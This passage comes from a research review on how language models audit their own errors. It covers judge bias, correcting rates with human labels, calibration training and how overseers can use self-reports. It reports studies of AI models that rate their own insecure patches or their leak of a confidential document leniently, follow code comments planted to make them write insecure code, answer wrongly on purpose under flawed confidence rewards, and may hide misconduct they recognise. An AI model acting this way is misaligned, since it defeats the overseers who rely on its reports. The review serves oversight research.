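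*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) offers some support for Sun and colleagues, since its detector performed about equally well overall however the text was split. But splitting by sentence caught more errors, and extracting claims from the whole text raised fewer false alarms, so the number of flags could still depend on the method.

The mismatch can't explain Qwen3-8B's low reported rate if its claims were about as detailed as the judge's. The judge found about 6.8 unsupported claims per Qwen response. Even if all 3.8 claims missing from Qwen's list were unsupported, about 3 of the 10.3 claims it listed (about 30%) would be too, but Qwen flagged only 13.0%. GPT-5.5's figures are much harder to interpret because its list was almost three times as long as the judge's. Its reported rate was 8 points above its measured rate, but the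 difference could come from the way it divided its claims.

### Do judges favor related models?

The judge came from the same developer as one of the twelve models, Claude-Opus-4-6, which had the second-lowest measured error rate. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of favoritism in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models answer 620 medical questions and rank all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. All eight favored their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other models did. The preference was about as strong for a developer's two models taken together, but that average includes each model's preference for its own answers.

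Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked their own answers 0.97 and 0.65 places higher than other judges did, but their scores for those answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, differed from other judges' by only +0.02 and −0.09. The small score differences are mildly reassuring, because scoring is closer than ranking to what the judge did in the twelve-model experiment. However, a judge that is strict with everyone can favor itself without giving itself high scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

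*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges' preference for their own model family more directly, because no judge graded its own output. Judges from four open-weight families gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same family's answers. Controlling for human judgements of quality didn't reduce the effect. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced it by 61%, so much of it may come from familiarity. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges slightly favored their own families, but a Qwen judge was slightly harder on its own.

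Favoritism towards Claude-Opus-4-6 couldn't explain the negative correlation between reported and measured rates, though. If favoritism had lowered that model's measured rate by 6 points, correcting for it would strengthen the negative correlation from −0.60 to −0.68.

Errors that the judge shares with several of the models could matter more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even across developers. If the judge accepts the same unwarranted guesses that other strong models make, those models' measured error rates will be too low. Several strong models also reported high rates, so this could contribute to the negative correlation.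 But Kim and colleagues also found that a judge that used its own answers as the key overrated models less accurate than itself, which would have the opposite effect. It is unclear which effect would be larger when judges label over-inference.

A second judge from another developer would be only a partial check. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 91–93% of pairs of responses correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

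*effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]*

For these three judges, the result is 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Adding weaker judges can help because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8.

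### Correcting a judged rate with human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's rate with the formula that corrects a self-audit, *p = (q − f) / (h − f)*, where *q*, *h* and *f* now describe the judge's flags instead of the model's. The corrected rate has a wider margin of error because *h* and *f* are estimates too. If *n* is the number of judged claims, and people have labelled *m*<sub>u</sub> unsupported and *m*<sub>s</sub> sound ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

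*[q(1 − q)/n + p²h(1 − h)/m*<sub>u</sub> *+ (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m*<sub>s</sub>*] / (h − f)²*

GPT-4o-mini's measured rate of 45.1% comes from 10,408 claims, so its margin of error appears to be about ±1 point. Suppose people labelled 200 of those claims and found that the judge flagged 90% of the unsupported ones and 1% of the sound ones, roughly what the existing sample of 400 suggests for all models together. The corrected rate would be 49.6%, with a margin of ±3.6 points. Using the 200 labels without the judge would give a margin of ±6.9 points, so a judge this good is still worth using. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many unsupported claims the judge misses. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most.

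Each model needs its own labels, as with self-audits, and Kim and colleagues advise checking every pairing of judge and model. Covering all twelve models would take 2,400 labels, six times as many as Sun and colleagues collected. The margin of error for the difference between two models would be about ±5 points, small enough to distinguish Qwen3-8B from Gemini-3.1-pro but not most neighboring models in the ranking.

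Fiedler recommends reporting *h*, *f* and *h − f* with intervals for each model, and making weaker claims if *h − f* is low or differs between models. These checks can still miss a misleading comparison. On a set of mathematics questions, they showed no clear difference in how well the judge graded two models whose true accuracies differed by 0.3 points. But the judge's raw grades put the better model 4.6 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

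Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the error rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's grades on the remaining answers. The method gives those grades little weight when the judge is poor. It estimated the mathematics gap at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. On the biology questions, where the raw grades had put the wrong model ahead, PPI++ put the right one ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7.

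## What changes a model's strictness, and what changes its ability to tell right from wrong?

Comparing finished models shows that they differ in strictness and sensitivity, but not why. Experiments that change one condition, such as the prompt or the training, give better evidence about causes. A change that only makes a model more lenient leaves its AUROC the same, so if the AUROC changes, the model must be ranking its claims differently.

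### Grading one's own earlier reply

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judge an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as their own. It compared three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

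The code-correctness test measured both leniency and ranking. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automated tests then showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

General leniency can't explain this drop. Suppose a model rates three right patches and three wrong ones, and an observer accepts every patch rated 7 or higher.

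| | Right patches | Wrong patches | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 |
| Every rating 1 point higher | 8, 9, 10 | 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| Only wrong patches 3 points higher | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 7, 9 | 0.67 |

If every rating rises by 1 point, the observer accepts one wrong patch but can correct this by raising the cut-off to 8. If only the wrong patches gain a point, no cut-off accepts all the right patches and rejects all the wrong ones. GPT-5's ratings changed more like the second case, because its wrong patches gained more than its right ones. Both its threshold and its ranking changed. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, since a patch already rated 9 has little room to rise.

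Other tests show only that models become more lenient. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in software files telling the model to write insecure code, and kept the patches in which it complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. All these patches were unsafe, so the test can't show whether the model became worse at telling safe code from unsafe code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. The opposite shift was five to ten times less common.

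Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. In a new conversation, average ratings of the same insecure patches usually stayed within 0.5 points of each other, whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the patch was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating had no consistent effect.

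### Why tests on other models' outputs can mislead

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own patches and one another's, always presenting the patch as the rater's earlier reply. The bias raised ratings most when the rater had actually written the patch. The researchers conclude that models recognise their own output in some way, but how this happens is unknown.

Developers could easily miss the problem because they often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 when GPT-5 rated its own patches. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rating one's own work, because the rater also changes. But GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on its own patches in a new conversation, so its lower scores don't come from a general inability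 to judge code.

The bell-curve model used earlier gives a rough idea of how many more wrong patches would be accepted. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a separation of 3.3 standard deviations between the ratings of right and wrong patches. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would accept 95% of the right patches and 5% of the wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a separation of only 1.7. If the separation shrank only because the wrong patches were rated higher, the same cut-off would accept 46% of them, while a developer who had chosen it using other models' patches would expect about 5%.

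In the twelve-model experiment, each model audited its own responses, so the AUROCs don't have this flaw. The bias could still have made some models more lenient than others. Khullar and colleagues found larger shifts among smaller and open-weight models in their question-answering tests. That would fit Qwen3-8B's low reported rate, although Kimi-K2.5 is also open-weight and had the highest. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating each self-audit with the response pasted into a new conversation as the user's text.

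The coding and office tests were short and simple. We don't yet know how large the bias is when an agent works for hours and then reviews its own work.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

Servajean and Servajean tested whether warning their three models that an answer carried a high risk would make them more cautious about giving it. The table shows the decision threshold, *c*, when the models judged whether sentences came from speech or writing. A lower *c* means the model needs stronger evidence to give the first answer.

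| Model | First answer risky | No risk stated | Second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

GPT-5's threshold changed the most. With a d′ of 2.3 and equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, its thresholds imply that it would give the second answer 76% of the time when the first answer was risky and 29% of the time when the second was. Its threshold moved in the appropriate direction on all three tasks. The other models' thresholds usually did too, but by less, and on this task a warning about the second answer hardly changed Mistral's.

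The warning had much less effect on the ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Only 4 of 27 comparisons showed a clear change in d′, and the largest was a 41% difference for GPT-5 when it looked for a missing "the".

This result concerns only the type-1 threshold. The models didn't rate their confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about costs would make a self-audit stricter.

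Declining to answer involves a type-2 threshold, because the model must judge whether its likely answer is good enough. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. They fitted a curve to each model's choices:

*P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)*

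Confidence is the model's confidence in its answer before it had the option to abstain, and β₁ is negative because confident models abstain less. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which a model abstains half the time:

*threshold = −(β₀ + β₂ × difficulty) / β₁*

The researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the models changed how often they abstained when that threshold changed. Models also abstained at different rates without such an instruction. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few for the main analysis.

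Abstention can also change while the threshold stays where it is. Kumaran and colleagues computed the difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activations on correct answers with high and low confidence. Adding this difference to its activations on other questions made Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more. They attributed most of the effect to a change in Gemma's confidence, not in how it used its confidence to decide. Someone who saw only the abstention rate could not tell these causes apart.

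### Does temperature move only the threshold?

A model gives each possible next token a score *z*, which it converts to a probability using the temperature *T*:

*p*<sub>i</sub> *= exp(z*<sub>i</sub>*/T) / Σ exp(z*<sub>j</sub>*/T)*

Raising *T* makes the probabilities more even but keeps the tokens in the same order. This resembles a change of threshold, which alters responses without altering the evidence. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the idea with three small models, 8,000 factual questions and seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. If it were right, temperature would move the threshold and leave the AUROC unchanged. These are the TriviaQA results at the lowest and highest temperatures:

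| Model | AUROC, T = 0.1 | AUROC, T = 2.0 | Threshold, T = 0.1 | Threshold, T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Strictness and sensitivity both changed, as fewer answers counted as confident and confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the models had not gained knowledge, since Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

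Unlike a threshold, temperature also changes the answer. A person who becomes more cautious still sees the same faint light, but a model at a higher temperature may write something different. Some of the added errors are probably words to which the model assigned a low probability, which makes them easy to detect. The experiment also measures confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens, so it doesn't show how temperature affects stated confidence or a self-audit.

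Cacioli also compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The two versions had almost the same sensitivity on a measure similar to d′ (1.45 and 1.39), but their thresholds differed by 0.48, so Cacioli concludes that instruction tuning mainly changed the threshold. The AUROCs fit this conclusion less well, at 0.836 for the base model and 0.773 for the tuned one. However, the study used the scorer that rejected many long answers. With Cacioli's corrected scorer, the AUROC gap was only 0.014, which supports the original conclusion.

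A system prompt that encouraged conservative answers was less effective. It made the two tuned models refuse 8.0% and 10.6% of the questions, but moved the threshold by no more than 0.11 and reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. An instruction meant to change only strictness can also make a model's confidence less informative.

### The choice of confidence scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence on different numerical scales. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common ratings made up 78.2% to 92.1% of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68.4% of questions but was right on only about 79% of those.

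Unusual scales reduced the crowding but didn't remove it. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of ratings were still multiples of five, and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell well outside the permitted range. The models seem more likely to give familiar numbers, even when the instructions give those numbers a different meaning.

Dai and Wang also report that a scale of 0 to 20 produced better metacognitive efficiency than 0 to 100 for all six models and a seventh, smaller one. GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale of 0 to 5 was worse than 0 to 20 for every model. Raising the bottom of the scale also lowered efficiency. With a range of 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69.

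These figures make it hard to tell whether the ranking changed. The calculation converts every scale to run from 0 to 1, then counts a rating as high if it exceeds a fixed cut-off, such as 0.9. A rating of 95 would then count as high on a scale of 0 to 100, where it becomes 0.95, but as low on a scale of 60 to 100, where it becomes 0.875. A model that kept giving ratings of 95 would therefore seem to have changed, although its ranking of answers was the same. The method also derives both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, the same problem that led Cacioli to withdraw some M-ratios. Comparing the AUROC on each scale would be a better test.

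The crowding is well established and is a reason to check which numbers a model uses before setting a threshold. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain.

### Training a model to know what it knows

The training method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* makes many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the model's weights towards the copies that score highest. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows each answer. A right answer with a "yes" earns 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earns 0, and any answer with a "no" earns 1. The model therefore can't gain by deliberately answering wrongly and then saying "no".

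The published rates show how the responses of two of the models changed:

| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |
| Llama3.2 3B, before | 17% | 12% | 0.20 |
| Llama3.2 3B, after | 73% | 39% | 0.89 |

Qwen claimed to know far fewer of the answers it got wrong, but as many as before of those it got right. Llama became much more lenient, but also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In both cases, the improvement was more than a change of threshold. Qwen's accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, so higher accuracy can't explain its gain. The AUROC, which uses the model's probability of saying "yes" and not just its choice, rose to about 0.75 for all three Qwen models in the study.

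Some of the improvement carried over to new material. The researchers taught the Qwen model facts about invented events, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its type-2 d′ on the invented facts still rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The models also improved on other question sets, in other languages, and when a new prompt invited them to reply "I don't know". They therefore probably did not just memorise which trivia questions they could answer. Because the scores compare answers to different questions, the models could still have improved by learning to recognise difficult questions.

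In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state numerical confidence. They asked each model every question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure. After training, each model can state its confidence after answering only once.

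On new questions from the same sources, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy hardly changed. On grade-school mathematics, for example, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The training therefore improved the ranking and reduced overconfidence. The gains were smaller on medical, legal and other unfamiliar questions.

They also didn't reliably carry over to a different form of self-assessment. A model trained to state its confidence in one answer did not necessarily get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and the reverse was also true. Training on both tasks produced broader improvements. A model that has learned to give good confidence percentages might therefore still need separate training to label unsupported claims in a long text.

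### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which often rewards only right answers and so gives a model no reason to admit doubt. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an alternative that Damani and colleagues developed, in which the reward also depends on stated confidence. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, a common version is

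*reward = z − (c − z)²*

The average reward is the model's accuracy minus its Brier score, so better calibration and better resolution both raise it. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating *c = p*, which gives *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a small change to the reward can destroy a model's accuracy. If the reward is only −(*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model can get the maximum by answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions, even though it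 could still be almost perfectly calibrated.

Doubling the confidence penalty in the combined reward caused a less obvious failure. With the best choice of *c*, the average reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model should deliberately answer wrongly whenever it is more likely than not to get a question wrong. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest group and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% for a model rewarded only for right answers.

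Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that never favor deliberate errors but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. When they trained three small models with these rewards, average confidence relative to accuracy generally shifted in the intended direction, except in one set of runs where many answers had an invalid format. This is direct evidence that training can set a model's strictness, so two developers could produce models that rank their answers equally well but differ in how many they flag. However, a shift in average confidence doesn't show whether the ranking improved.

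*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on calibrated confidence reduced a model's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.469 to 0.255, but also reduced its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model became less overconfident but slightly worse at identifying its errors. Recalibrating its confidence afterwards could reduce the calibration error further, but could not restore its lost ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

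The same supervised training was more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning that rewarded good confidence estimates. Across five such methods, models that had the supervised training first ended with lower average calibration error and higher average AUROC than models that didn't, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. With one method, calibration error on a set of mathematics questions was 0.088 with the supervised training and 0.291 without it, and AUROC was 0.760 with it and 0.636 without it. The prepared models also relied less on a few confidence values, which may have helped by leaving fewer ties in confidence between right and wrong answers.

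## What can an overseer conclude from each measurement?

An overseer is anyone who has to decide how far to rely on a model. Because different decisions need different evidence, a self-audit that is good enough for one can be misleading for another.

| Decision | What the overseer needs | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Which of one model's outputs to review | A good ranking of outputs within each kind of task | An AUROC pooled over different tasks |
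| Whether to accept answers above a confidence cut-off | The share of answers near and above the cut-off that are right | A low average calibration error |
| Which model makes fewer errors | Outside measurement of each model's errors | Reported error rates |
| Which model knows its own errors better | A measure that allows for accuracy | Raw AUROCs or calibration errors |
| What a model's error rate is | Self-reports plus a labelled sample of that model's claims | Self-reports alone |
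| Whether a model will admit misconduct | Tests in which the model has a reason to hide it | Tests on honest mistakes |

### Choosing what to review

Self-audits are most useful for deciding what to check first. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 400 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. A random selection would contain about 80 errors. If the model's doubt scores have an AUROC of 0.80, and the scores for correct and wrong claims form bell curves of equal width, the 200 most doubtful claims would contain about 157 errors.

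The figure comes from finding the threshold *t* above which exactly 200 claims lie. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a separation of 1.19, so

*400 × Φ(1.19 − t) + 600 × Φ(−t) = 200*

The solution is *t* = 1.46, which puts 157 wrong claims and 43 right ones above the threshold. A reviewer who picked claims at random would need about 390 checks to find as many errors. At three minutes a check, the self-audit saves nearly ten hours and requires only one extra request to the model for each output.

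The review still leaves 243 errors among the 800 unchecked claims, an error rate of 30%. To find 360 of the 400 errors, the reviewer would have to check about 680 claims. An overseer can use a self-audit with this AUROC to find errors with fewer checks, but can't assume that the unreviewed claims are correct.

The benefit depends heavily on the AUROC:

| AUROC | Errors among the 200 most doubtful claims |
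|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 |
| 0.58 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 117 |
| 0.80 | 157 |
| 0.90 | 183 |
| 1.00 | 200 |

The number of errors a reviewer finds also depends on where the errors fall in the model's confidence ranking. Suppose a model gives its lowest confidence to 60% of its wrong claims, and its confidence doesn't separate the rest from right ones. Its AUROC is 0.80, and its 200 lowest-confidence claims are all wrong. Another model gives its highest confidence to 60% of its right claims, and its confidence doesn't separate the rest from wrong ones. Its AUROC is also 0.80, but a reviewer who checks 200 of its lowest-confidence claims finds only about 125 errors. An overseer with a fixed budget should therefore measure both the AUROC and the number of errors a review would find within that budget.

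The ranking needs to work within each task, because the overseer already knows which task each output came from. If 1,000 claims came equally from the home and gift tasks of the twelve-model experiment, which had over-inference rates of 57.8% and 27.0%, checking 200 claims at random would find about 85 errors. Checking 200 claims from the home task alone would find about 116 without any self-audit, so a self-audit is worth adding only if it helps the overseer find more than that.

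When some errors do more harm than others, a reviewer needs calibrated probabilities to weigh doubt against harm and decide which claims to check first. A claim rated 20% likely to be wrong, with a harm of 10, has an expected harm of 2, while a claim rated 60% likely to be wrong, with a harm of 2, has an expected harm of 1.2. The reviewer should therefore check the 20% claim first. But if claims rated 20% are actually wrong only 5% of the time, that claim's expected harm is 0.5 and the reviewer should check it second.

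The overseer may also be able to improve the audit by running it in a new conversation, since models tend to be more lenient towards their own earlier replies. For systems that remember facts about users, Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored claim as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence, or generated without evidence. A reviewer could then start with the claims that have no linked evidence, however confident the model is in them.

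### Accepting answers above a cut-off

An overseer may want to accept confident answers without checking them. If a check costs *k* and an accepted error costs *L*, accepting an answer is cheaper when its chance of being right is above

*cut-off = 1 − k / L*

If a check costs $2 and a missed error costs $40, checking a claim is worth the cost when the model's confidence in it is below 95%. This assumes that a check always finds the error and that the model's stated confidence is accurate.

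The average calibration error can be low even when a model is overconfident in the answers above the cut-off. Suppose a model gives 800 answers a confidence of 70% and is right on 70% of them, and gives another 200 a confidence of 98% but is right on only 88%. Its expected calibration error is only 0.02. The overseer accepts the 200 confident answers and expects four errors, at a cost of $160. There are actually 24, which cost $960, more than the $400 it would have cost to check all 200.

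An overseer can check the answers above a confidence cut-off by labeling a random sample of them. If 59 sampled answers are all right, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers above the cut-off are wrong. However, a model with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test only 30% of the time. A larger sample would allow a few errors, so such a model would pass more often.

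Answers just above the cut-off need separate attention, because very reliable answers at 99% confidence can hide unreliable ones at 95%. Each model also needs its own cut-off, as Sun and colleagues recommend for self-audits.

### When the ranking fails on harder questions

A cut-off that works on one set of questions can fail on another. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looked up medical documents only when the model seemed unsure. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, first answered each multiple-choice question from memory. If the probabilities of its two most probable options were far enough apart, the system kept the answer. Otherwise, it retrieved five documents and the model answered again.

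The researchers used 500 questions from each of three sets. The table compares answering from memory with always retrieving documents.

| Question set | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence ranked answers well on the two easier sets but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where documents helped most. In a separate comparison, three measures based on token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83 on the easier sets and 0.45 to 0.47 on the specialist set.

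The researchers tried five ways of correcting the confidence scores on the specialist questions, and the best raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. With every method, the best cut-off meant retrieving documents for all the questions.

Better self-knowledge would have made little difference here. Retrieving documents turned only 13 of the 500 specialist answers from right to wrong, so a system that perfectly identified when the model was already right could have gained at most 2.6 percentage points over always retrieving. Whether to retrieve depends on how much the documents help as well as on whether the model's first answer is right. She and her colleagues recommend retrieving by default when nobody has tested the model's confidence on similar questions.

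They also asked five newer models to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. On the specialist questions, the AUROCs ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus, the only model clearly above chance. GLM-5.1 scored 0.84 on the licensing exam and 0.54 on the specialist questions. The drop is less certain than it looks because GLM-5.1 got only ten exam questions wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were near chance even on the easier sets.

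An AUROC from an easy test gives little assurance about difficult cases, although the study covers only multiple-choice questions in medicine, and harder questions don't necessarily make the ranking worse. An overseer should test the self-audit on the hardest questions the model will face, with enough right and wrong answers to measure the ranking.

### Choosing between models

To find out which model makes fewer errors, someone has to check the models' outputs. If two models have error rates of 35% and 49%, roughly the extremes of the twelve-model experiment, about 200 labelled claims from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 36% and 42%, the same chance takes about 1,000 from each. Claims from the same response often share errors, so a real study would need more.

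Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for measuring its behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a right answer under pressure or break a rule. Across nine sets of tests, the average correlation between these predictions and the models' measured behavior in different situations was 0.04. The correlation was 0.16 when the models were asked about AI agents in general, and 0.53 when the average measured behavior of other models was used as the prediction.

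Models also predicted a rate of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. These were forecasts, whereas a self-audit lets the model read what it actually wrote. But the results give an overseer little reason to choose a model because it predicts that it will behave well.

An overseer choosing between models should compare the errors left after the planned amount of review. Suppose model X makes 360 errors in 1,000 claims and has an AUROC of 0.58, while model Y makes 420 and has an AUROC of 0.83. If a reviewer checks the 200 most doubtful claims from each, about 269 of X's errors and 252 of Y's remain. Y is the better choice with this much review, although X would be better with none.

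Comparing how well models know themselves has to account for differences in their accuracy. The M-ratio does this for two-choice tasks, but for open-ended work it is safer to compare models with similar error rates.

Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, proposed using two models' self-knowledge to choose between them case by case. Their method gives a selection algorithm four numbers for each image: each model's confidence in its current answer, and each model's meta-d′ over the last 100 images. The algorithm chooses one model's answer, then adjusts its future choices based on whether that answer was right. The method updates meta-d′ every 50 images, so it can respond if a model's confidence becomes less informative.

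The researchers tested the method on image classifiers, not on models that write text. After 1,000 images, the combined system was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better model in each of four pairs. The first 100 images only set the starting values, so a gain of 1.4 points is about 13 of the remaining 900 images. For two pairs of models that match images with text, the gains after 4,000 images were 0.1 and 1.0 points. These models were about 95% and 98% accurate on their own, so they had less room to improve.

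The test doesn't show how much meta-d′ contributed. The algorithm also used the models' current confidence and learned from the right answer after every choice, and the test didn't include a version without meta-d′. Meta-d′ itself rises with accuracy, so it may have helped mainly by showing which model had recently been more accurate. That would still be useful for selecting answers, but it wouldn't be evidence of better self-knowledge. An overseer of open-ended work would also rarely be given the right answer after every choice, as the algorithm was.

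### Estimating an error rate from self-reports

A labelled sample lets the overseer correct a model's reported error rate. Suppose people label 400 random claims from model A and find 160 wrong and 240 sound. The model had flagged 96 of the wrong claims and 24 of the sound ones, so *h* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.10. In a new batch of 10,000 claims, it flags 35%. The corrected error rate is

*(0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 50%*

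The result is much less certain when *h* is close to *f*. Suppose model B, with a labelled sample of the same size, flags 35% of its wrong claims and 25% of its sound ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| *f* | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| *h − f* | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reported rate in the new batch | 35% | 30% |
| Corrected rate | 50% | 50% |
| Margin of error | ±9 points | ±47 points |

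If the reported rate shifts by one percentage point, the corrected rate changes by 2 points for model A and 10 for model B.

The correction also assumes that *h* and *f* are the same in the new batch. If the new questions are harder and model A flags only 40% of its wrong claims, it will report an error rate of 25% when the true rate is 50%. The old values of *h* and *f* would then give a corrected rate of 30%, and the overseer couldn't detect the mistake from the calculation alone.

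Labelling claims from the new batch avoids both problems. The overseer samples flagged and unflagged claims separately and finds the share of each that is wrong. If *q* is the reported rate, *u* the share of flagged claims that are wrong and *v* the share of unflagged claims that are wrong, then

*error rate = q × u + (1 − q) × v*

For model A, 200 labels might cover 70 flagged claims, 60 of them wrong, and 130 unflagged claims, 40 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 0.35 × 60/70 + 0.65 × 40/130, or 50%, with a margin of about ±6 points. Without the self-audit, 200 random labels would give a margin of ±7 points, and reaching ±6 would take about 275 labels.

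For model B, the margin would be about ±7 points, the same as without the self-audit. A poor self-audit does no harm here because the formula never divides by *h* − *f*. Most of the evidence comes from the human labels, and the self-audit at best makes the estimate a little more precise.

### Will a model admit misconduct?

A model that makes an honest mistake may fail to report it because it doesn't recognise the mistake. With misconduct, it may recognise what it did and still not report it. The share of violations it reports is therefore a product:

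*h = share recognised × share of recognised violations reported*

A test that gives a model no reason to conceal its violations can measure how well it recognises them, but the model may report a smaller share of those it recognises when it has a reason to conceal them. If a model recognises 90% of its violations and reports all of those, *h* is 0.90. If it still recognises 90% but reports only 30% of those, *h* falls to 0.27.

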